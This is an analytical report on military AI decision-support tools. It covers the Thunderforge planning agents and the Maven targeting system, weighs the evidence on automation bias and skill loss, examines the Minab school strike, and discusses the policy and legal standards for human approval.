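### Thunderforge's agents

Thunderforge is the largest attempt to put language models into real planning headquarters. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for working with Silicon Valley, chose Scale AI to lead the project, with Microsoft supplying language models and Anduril supplying its data-sharing software. The first users are the Indo-Pacific Command, which is responsible for any war with China, and the European Command. DIU already had staff embedded at both headquarters (DefenseScoop,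 2025), which gave the developers some of the close contact with users that had helped the Pacific Fleet's project in the 1980s.

An agent, in this context, is a language model with a particular job and access to other software, such as databases or simulations. Thunderforge uses several, each acting as a kind of digital staff officer. IEEE Spectrum, as quoted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, describes agents that examine a plan from the viewpoints of different military domains and look for weaknesses that people have missed. If planners wanted to send a destroyer to fire missiles at an enemy port, the work might go as follows:

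1. The planners give the system their draft plan.
2. One agent looks up the ship's fuel and finds that it will need a tanker on the way back. Another finds that the nearest port where it can reload is a week away. A third looks at the threat from submarines. They work at the same time.
3. The system combines their findings. The tanker, for example, may have to wait in the area that the third agent considers most dangerous, which no agent would have noticed alone.
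4. Simulations test the plan and its alternatives against possible enemy responses.
5. The planners decide what to change.

This is mainly criticism of a human plan, the job INSPECT did for air campaigns in the 1990s. But DIU also wants the system to help draft plans, which would move it towards plan generation. The contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, describes agents that "refine proposed courses of action".

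Dan Tadross of Scale AI told IEEE Spectrum that operators would move from being "in the loop" to "on the loop", judging the agents' options instead of closely managing each process. Tadross, like Colonel Ohlund of the Air Force, uses these terms to describe a change in who does the work, not who approves the plan.

Using several agents helps only if they make different mistakes. Agents that consult the same faulty database will all repeat its errors, as the Pacific Fleet's program did with the equipment on its destroyers. Bryce Goodman, who led the project at DIU, also warned that a language model may write a convincing plan that sends a warship through the middle of Australia. A map check would catch that error, but it is harder to notice when a plan's stated reasons sound thoughtful without supporting its conclusion.

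The Indo-Pacific Command first used online AI tools in April 2025, in the opening half of Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy. Bob Stephenson, its director of requirements and resources, said in Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) that the command was using a language model to assess courses of action and would add Thunderforge's simulations in the second half. IEEE Spectrum reported a test of some of Thunderforge's functions in June. By March 2026 Stephenson was discussing the use of agents to track fuel, launchers and reloading at once, because each affects the others. These accounts show that a major headquarters wanted the technology, but not how well its staff planned with it.

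### Where the 36% comes from

Scale AI advertises a 36% cut in planning time on a page promoting an eBook. The figure is for strategic and operational planning in general.

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), citing Breaking Defense, gives a more precise version in which a "leading defense research organization" independently tested planning teams and found that they completed mission analysis 36% faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. The same item then describes Scale AI's eBook, so both versions probably come from the company. Neither gives the organisation's name, the number of teams, their times or the method of judging quality. It is also unclear whether the teams were at either command. The figure is therefore best treated as the vendor's claim.

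The two versions also differ in meaning. Mission analysis is one of seven steps in the Army's method. If it takes a quarter of the planning time, doing it in 36% less time shortens the whole process by 9%. The phrase "36% faster" is also ambiguous. It could mean that 100 minutes of work takes 64 minutes, or that the teams work at 1.36 times their usual speed and finish in about 74 minutes.

*Media Monitor* mentions another saving that might matter more. Building a scenario for a simulation traditionally takes specialists weeks, but agents can reportedly do it in hours. A staff that has to wait weeks will usually go without the simulation, so faster scenario-building could let it test plans it would otherwise only discuss. Scale AI itself has acknowledged in a paper on wargaming that trials so far have produced "too little comparative evidence" to guide the armed forces.

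In a small experiment described in Small Wars Journal (2026), 14 students did a mission analysis by the Army's usual method while two others built a set of agents on Palantir software to do the same job. The 14 students took about five hours, while the pair took two, one to set up the agents and one to produce the analysis. According to the article, the agents also wrote clearer and more concise mission statements.

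The group of 14 students used 70 person-hours over five hours, while the pair used four over two hours. But the larger group's time included half an hour on slides and half an hour on rehearsals, and each method had only one run. The comparison also leaves out what the students learned. All 14 in the larger group worked through the problem, whereas the pair spent half their time on the software.

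### Would officers lose the skill to check a plan?

Critics of these tools argue that officers can check a machine's plan only because they have made plans themselves. If the machine does the planning, each new group of officers gets less practice and becomes less able to check its plans, even as the staff depends on it more. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) makes this argument about what the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly. It argues that commanders acquire this ability by repeatedly making their own judgements under uncertainty, and that AI takes away the opportunities to do so.

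The argument is plausible, but the main figures cited for it are evidence of automation bias, not of deteriorating judgement. They come from research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80% of the time even when these were wrong. A person who defers to a machine may still be able to plan without it. To show a loss of skill, researchers would have to test the same officers before and after a long period of using the tools.

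Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a July 2025 wargame at the US Army War College in which a team had access to Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using it. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution. The team built on the plan it produced, which looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. About 30 minutes into play, the officers realised that the plan would not work. One still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

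This is a good example of anchoring, in which a first suggestion limits later thinking, but the evidence comes from one team in one game, and Wilcox and Metcalf call it anecdotal. The officers did find the flaw, so they had not lost the skill to do so, but they were slow to use it. A confident colonel with a bad idea might have delayed them just as long, and only a comparison with other teams could show whether the software was worse.

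Wilcox and Metcalf draw a broader conclusion from an exercise earlier that month, in which new Army strategists prepared American policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor Donovan raised the question of Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as a sign that such models inherently cannot come up with considerations that nothing in their data suggests. One omission by one model cannot establish that, especially since the students, who are supposed to have this ability, also left out Taiwan. But the exercise's lead facilitator, who had seen earlier classes tackle the subject, noticed the omission. This supports the critics' more modest point that it takes experience to see what a plan leaves out.

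Supporters reply that much staff work teaches nobody anything. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) describes officers spending hundreds of hours collecting data from incompatible computer systems before they can analyse it, and says the Pentagon wants AI to give headquarters "more time to actually think". Copying the capacity of road bridges from one database to another is unlikely to develop a commander's judgement, but writing the problem statement may, and that was one of the products assigned to the agents in the student experiment.

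There is little evidence that officers spend the time they save on thinking. The Marine Corps surveys did not measure this, and the student experiment recorded a saving of three hours but did not show that this led to a better plan. In the CAE experiment, people gave up some of their attention to the software. Many of the strongest claims also come from people with a stake in the outcome. Matthew Strohmeyer, who wrote *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* with Benjamin Jensen, is a director at Scale AI. Two Scale AI executives co-wrote an article in War on the Rocks and disclosed their commercial interest.

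That article also predicts smaller staffs, which is in tension with the promise of more time to think, because the same saved hours cannot provide both. Suppose software removes 36% of the work of a staff of 25. The headquarters can keep all 25 and give each of them more than a third of the day for thinking, or it can keep 16, who will be as busy as before.

A stronger argument for these tools is that they could give inexperienced planners more practice. A student who could fight the same battle against a computer every evening would make far more decisions in a year than exercises allow. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that an AI-supported wargame at the Army's staff college in November 2025 led novices to apply doctrine more deeply. If so, the novices did better with the software, but they would have to plan without it to show whether they had learned anything.

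Critics propose remedies that would let officers keep using the tools. Wilcox and Metcalf want officers to think a problem through before they consult a model, and to see models fail during officer training. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, proposes exercises with simulations and compulsory periods of reflection. Thinking first takes little extra effort and probably helps, but it is not a complete safeguard. In the Weasel experiment, most of the participants who omitted the same enemy plans as the software did had written their own lists before they saw the software's list.

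A staff college could test the critics' claim by teaching some classes with language models and others without them for a year. Every class would then write one plan unaided and check another in which the instructors had hidden mistakes. If the critics are right, the classes taught with models would write worse plans and find fewer mistakes.

The unaided part of that test is realistic, because a headquarters can lose access to its model. In late February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using tools from Anthropic, so the Indo-Pacific Command lost the company's model, Claude. By March the command had been using AI throughout its headquarters for more than a year. Stephenson said in Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it's working to adjust* (2026) that the command was speeding up a plan to become "model-neutral", so that it could switch to another company's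 model. Switching would solve the loss of one supplier, but officers at a headquarters that had lost its connection would still have to write the plan themselves.

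## Maven Smart System: human approval under wartime pressure

Claude, the language model that the Indo-Pacific Command had to give up in early 2026, also ran inside Maven Smart System, which American headquarters use to find, choose and strike targets. With Maven's help, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That day they hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. The admiral in charge of the campaign says humans make every final decision on what to shoot, so the school strike is a test of how much protection a human decision gives.

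The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, which had far more drone video than their analysts could watch. Google worked on it until 2018, when it withdrew after employees protested. Palantir, which makes software for combining data, then became the main contractor.

### From an image to a strike

Suppose a drone films a missile launcher parked beside a row of warehouses. CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes what would happen next in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, as does Probasco (2024) in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

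1. A computer-vision model detects the launcher and draws a yellow box around it on an analyst's screen.
2. The analyst confirms or rejects the label, and can call up radar images, intercepted signals and other intelligence about the same place on one map.
3. The staff decides whether the launcher is a lawful target and how urgent it is.
4. Maven ranks the weapons that could hit it by time to strike, distance and fuel, and an officer picks one.
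5. The request goes up the chain of command, and a commander approves or refuses it.
6. The chosen unit fires, and analysts use new images of the site to assess the damage.

Most of the time Maven saves comes from searching images, matching weapons to targets and passing work between desks. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that staffs used to do this in eight or nine separate systems and moved each detection between them by hand. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources for its version of Maven in 2024.

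A target can also come from a list that analysts drew up years earlier. The analyst then checks an old record rather than a new detection in video.

Probasco calls Maven a decision support system because people still approve each request. Claude had a smaller role. It worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not create targets directly, according to The New York Times (2026). A former Maven technology chief quoted by CSIS said that language models can also find patterns in thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. Maven also has some functions for advance planning. In June 2025, it gained a link to the Army's system for planning helicopter missions, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*.

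An analyst's confirmation matters because the software makes mistakes. In tests made public in 2024, people identified objects correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. The models have probably improved since then.

### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which programmers and soldiers tested and rewrote the system every 90 days. Probasco reports that the corps, using about 20 people, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many regard as the most efficient in American history.

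DARPA had wanted JAGUAR to cut air operations staffs by a factor of ten, so a factor of 100 would be extraordinary. But the comparison is between an exercise and a war, and Probasco, who relied mainly on interviews with people involved in the project, gives no figures for speed or mistakes. The comparison is good evidence that far fewer people can process targets with Maven, but little evidence of how often they choose the wrong one.

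Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, each choosing or dismissing a target. In a cell of 20, one person handling each decision would have 72 seconds, or 36 seconds each if two people had to look at every target.

A headquarters could use the time Maven saves to study each target for longer. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that analysts once spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. In a ten-hour shift, that leaves 18 minutes for analysis. If software halved the time spent collecting, analysts could spend more than five hours of the shift studying the same targets, or they could process almost twice as many with no extra time for each. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour or judgement, but that depends on how a commander uses the time saved.

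### From one corps to NATO

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that the number later reached roughly 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that it doubles every six months. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered Maven to be made a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the Pentagon's budget. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

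NATO's operational headquarters adopted its own version in April 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). SHAPE, the alliance's military headquarters in Belgium, announced in *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) that the system had reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026. This means the software met the headquarters' requirements. NATO's security board also cleared it to run on classified networks. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reported in November that Maven had reached only "initial" capability. The two sources may be using different criteria, since software can be complete before every staff is ready to use it.

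The exercises before the announcement show that NATO staffs used Maven widely, but not that they planned better with it. They first tried it in May 2025. *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025) described a larger exercise later that year as the first real test. The commander of NATO's Joint Warfare Centre said that in the May 2026 exercise the staff tested functions that "automated scripting and opposition forces responses". These functions help exercise organisers write events and play the enemy. SHAPE published no planning times, error rates or comparison with staffs working without Maven.

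NATO's version has more than 10,000 users, according to AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. Colonel Arnel David, who leads the project, told Forces News that generals and admirals support it but many of his peers would rather "stick with the PowerPoint". Some governments object to the supplier, Palantir, more than to the software. AFCEA reports that the Dutch House of Representatives wants an alternative to Palantir within two years, and that France has tested its own command system.

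### The first day of the war

The figure of 1,000 targets in 24 hours comes from Central Command. By 5 March the total had passed 2,000, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), and later that month the command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, put it at more than 5,500. Cooper said in a video reported by DefenseScoop that AI tools do in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

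It is uncertain how much of this pace is due to Maven. CSIS calls 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which implies an earlier limit of about 100 a day. But Cooper described the campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, and an assault half the size of this one would have far exceeded 100 targets a day. Both claims can be true only if they measure different things. The number of available aircraft and missiles also limits how many targets a force can strike, and Maven does not increase that number.

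### What is known about Minab

The Associated Press (2026) reports that at least one American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh school. The New York Times examined satellite images and videos that indicate a precision strike at about the same time as attacks on a neighbouring naval base. The base belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and was a lawful target, as Just Security notes. A letter from about two dozen senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), reports at least 175 deaths, including about 120 children, while Iranian state media report that 168 children and 14 adults died.

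The Pentagon has not formally accepted blame, but anonymous officials have given several news organisations similar accounts of the main cause. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible, and that planners may have used outdated data. The Washington Post's (2026) sources thought the target list was probably wrong. President Trump, who had earlier blamed Iran, said in July that "it is possible" that old intelligence or an American mistake was responsible.

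Two accounts are more specific but rest on fewer sources. According to press reports summarised in the senators' letter, an analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school. The analyst recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. Other analysts reviewed the site several times in later years, but nobody updated the database.

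Cohen, in CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed alerts warning that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date, and that two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". The alerts were in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). It is unclear whether that platform was Maven or a separate system.

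AI's role is the most disputed point. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and attributed it to ordinary human failure. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's review who blamed overreliance on AI, as well as flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, summarised that investigation, but its headline goes too far because the Pentagon itself has published nothing.

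Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Both companies have an interest in giving these answers. Officials also have an interest in blaming a program or a seven-year-old record, because this draws attention away from the commanders who approved the target.

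The official findings could settle some of this. An investigator submitted a report in April, but Central Command kept it. Advisers to the defense secretary then told staff that it would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November.

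The secrecy may have affected later strikes. Cohen's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders still choosing targets could have used it to avoid the same mistake. The Pentagon also did not order the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. An American official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage.

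### Was there time to check?

The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed each target or when. The table gives rough estimates of the time available per target for a single final approver, and of the time for each check if 20 reviewers are on duty throughout. It uses two extreme assumptions about timing. The first is that people made all 1,000 decisions during the 24 hours of the strikes. The second is that they spread the decisions over three weeks of 12-hour days, since the senators' letter says that the administration spent weeks planning the war.

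| When people decide | One final approver | 20 reviewers, one check per target | 20 reviewers, three checks per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the 24 hours | 86 seconds | 29 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Over three weeks | 15 minutes | 5 hours | 1 hour 41 minutes |

A commander with 86 seconds can read a summary but cannot examine years of satellite images, and even 15 minutes leaves little time to do so. The final approver therefore mostly confirms that other people have done their checks, and the protection against mistakes depends on those people.

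The school was in a fixed place beside a known base, so planners could probably have checked it before the war. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 targets carried a warning about old intelligence, and an analyst needed four hours to verify each one. That would take 800 hours, which twenty analysts could finish in three and a half days. If they began on the first day of strikes and worked in shifts around the clock, they would get through only 120 targets that day. If CNN's sources are right that commanders were rushing to supply targets for the start of the war, the pressure came more from the deadline than from the speed of the software.

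More approvals would not necessarily have helped, because reviewers who rely on the same outdated record will repeat its error, as software agents do when they share a faulty database. The analyst who noticed the school in 2019 had the independent information the reviewers needed, but it was in a different database.

### Experiments on automation bias

If officials relied too much on AI, as Bloomberg's sources say, automation bias may be the reason. Researchers have rarely tested for this bias among people who choose targets for a living, so the best experiments use other participants.

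In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues published the study that most closely matches targeting. In their simulation of drone warfare, participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark, identified it as enemy or civilian, and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave its opinion, and participants could change their minds. The robot disagreed at random, but participants deferred to it in most of these cases (about two-thirds in the larger of the two experiments). Their initial answers were right about 70% of the time, and the robot's advice reduced this to about 50%.

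Those participants were students and members of the public, who had seen each image for less than a second and had little reason to trust their memory. An intelligence analyst has training and can look at an image again. But the participants had the advantage of forming an opinion before they received the machine's answer, whereas a Maven user who sees a yellow box around an object starts with the machine's answer.

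Training does not remove the problem. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator with a false automatic warning of an engine fire. Every pilot who received the warning shut the engine down, even though its other instruments showed nothing wrong. The pilots later said they would want more than one sign of a fire before shutting an engine down.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a much larger group, 9,000 adults in nine countries, in a 2024 study. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, and could revise their answer after advice from a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. An armed force that gives 80,000 people a short course in Maven may therefore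 be producing the kind of user most likely to defer to it. However, the participants were not soldiers either, and misidentifying an aircraft on a screen has none of the consequences of misidentifying a real one.

How a force organises the work also matters. Kahn, Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita compared two American air defence systems for CSET in 2024 and concluded that a human in the loop cannot prevent every error. The rules and training for the Army's Patriot crews encouraged them to trust the machine, while the Navy's Aegis crews kept closer control. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three airmen. Differences in the systems' tasks and the crowded airspace also contributed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

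In CNN's account of Minab, the commanders reportedly went ahead despite a warning from the machine, so the failure it describes is different from automation bias. Both failures could have happened if officers trusted the entry on the list but dismissed the alert attached to it. The remedies differ, because teaching officers to be sceptical of software might make them more likely to check an entry but could also give them another reason to dismiss an alert.

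### Human error, better checks and the cost of delay

Defenders of these systems can point out that people made the same mistake long before Maven. In May 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because officers had the wrong address for their intended target, a Yugoslav military agency. The embassy had moved to the site in 1996, but databases meant to prevent such strikes still listed its old address. An intelligence officer raised doubts about the target before the strike but failed to stop it.

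Belgrade shows that Minab could have happened without AI, but AI may still have made a difference, because a force that strikes more targets at the same error rate makes more errors. If one target in 500 is an uncaught error, a campaign of 100 targets will probably contain none, while one of 5,500 will contain about 11. Maven would have to make each decision considerably more accurate to keep the number of mistakes constant, and the Pentagon has published nothing to show whether it does.

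Maven's main purpose is to connect separate sources, and at Minab a software link between the analyst's 2019 remark and the targeting database might also have saved the school. NATO's version already has a stricter kind of check. If a country supplies an image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting, a tag keeps the image out of the targeting process. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the project's head of AI, told AFCEA that "you can't even make the mistake anymore".

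An officer in a hurry cannot click past a block of this kind, unlike the reported warnings in Iran. The same design could keep any target off the strike list until somebody has looked at a recent image. It would need an emergency override, which commanders might use as freely as they reportedly ignored the warnings. Requiring a named senior officer to record a reason for each override would at least make overrides slower and easier to investigate.

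The argument that delay costs lives is sound for some targets. Suppose a check takes an hour and a mobile launcher has a 20% chance of firing in that time and killing ten people. The delay costs two lives on average. If the check prevents one mistaken strike in 500, and such a strike would kill 100 people, it saves 0.2 lives on average, so the commander should fire. For a building on a naval base that has stood there for years, an hour's delay usually costs almost nothing, and the same check is worth making. (The figures are invented, and they ignore differences in who bears the risk.)

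Speed therefore matters most against targets that move or are about to attack. The first wave of a surprise attack may also have to hit everything at once, before the enemy can disperse. That is a reason to finish the checks beforehand, or to leave unchecked fixed targets for the second day.

### What policy and law require

American policy puts more conditions on weapons than on software that advises people. The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous ones that attack only what an operator has selected. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve every shot. Most fully autonomous weapons need a special review by senior officials before development and again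 before use.

Maven does not need that review, because people select the targets and order the strikes. This human approval means the system receives less scrutiny, even though a headquarters can use it against thousands of targets, while a single weapon can usually attack only a few. A 2021 Pentagon memorandum set out broader principles on responsible AI that did cover decision support, but they are much less specific.

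The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic followed the same division. According to CSIS, the company refused to permit "any lawful use" of Claude and wanted to keep its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Neither ban would have prevented Claude's use in Maven. The Pentagon has since reached agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI and Google to put their technology on classified networks. If it obtains the terms it wanted from Anthropic, the law will be the main limit on how it uses such models for decision support.

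The law of armed conflict places the same duties on people who plan or decide on an attack whether or not they use decision-support tools. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires them to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian. Under Article 52, they must presume that a school is not in military use if there is doubt. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts that it must distinguish civilian from military targets and take feasible precautions.

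Human approval alone does not satisfy these duties, and a commander who approves a target without adequate verification may break the law. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence at Minab shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The argument is strong if commanders ignored warnings after weeks of planning, but weaker if they had good reason to believe that somebody had verified the site, because their legal responsibility depends on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A mistaken attack is not automatically a war crime, which generally requires intent or knowledge, although some courts have accepted recklessness.

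Neither the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes international humanitarian law, nor CSET treats final human approval as sufficient. The ICRC wants decision support to assist human judgement without replacing it. Writing for the ICRC in 2024, Wen Zhou and Anna Rosalie Greipl warned that a faster tempo can leave people too little time to question a system's output, and argued that forces sometimes protect civilians better by slowing down. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025) is more favourable to the technology, but says commanders should define what each system is for, train its users and watch for biased data and overreliance.

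Faster software may raise the legal standard, because what is feasible depends on the time and means available. A staff that needed two days to compare a target with recent images could sometimes argue that it had no time to do so. That argument will be much harder to make if Admiral Cooper is right that such work now takes seconds.
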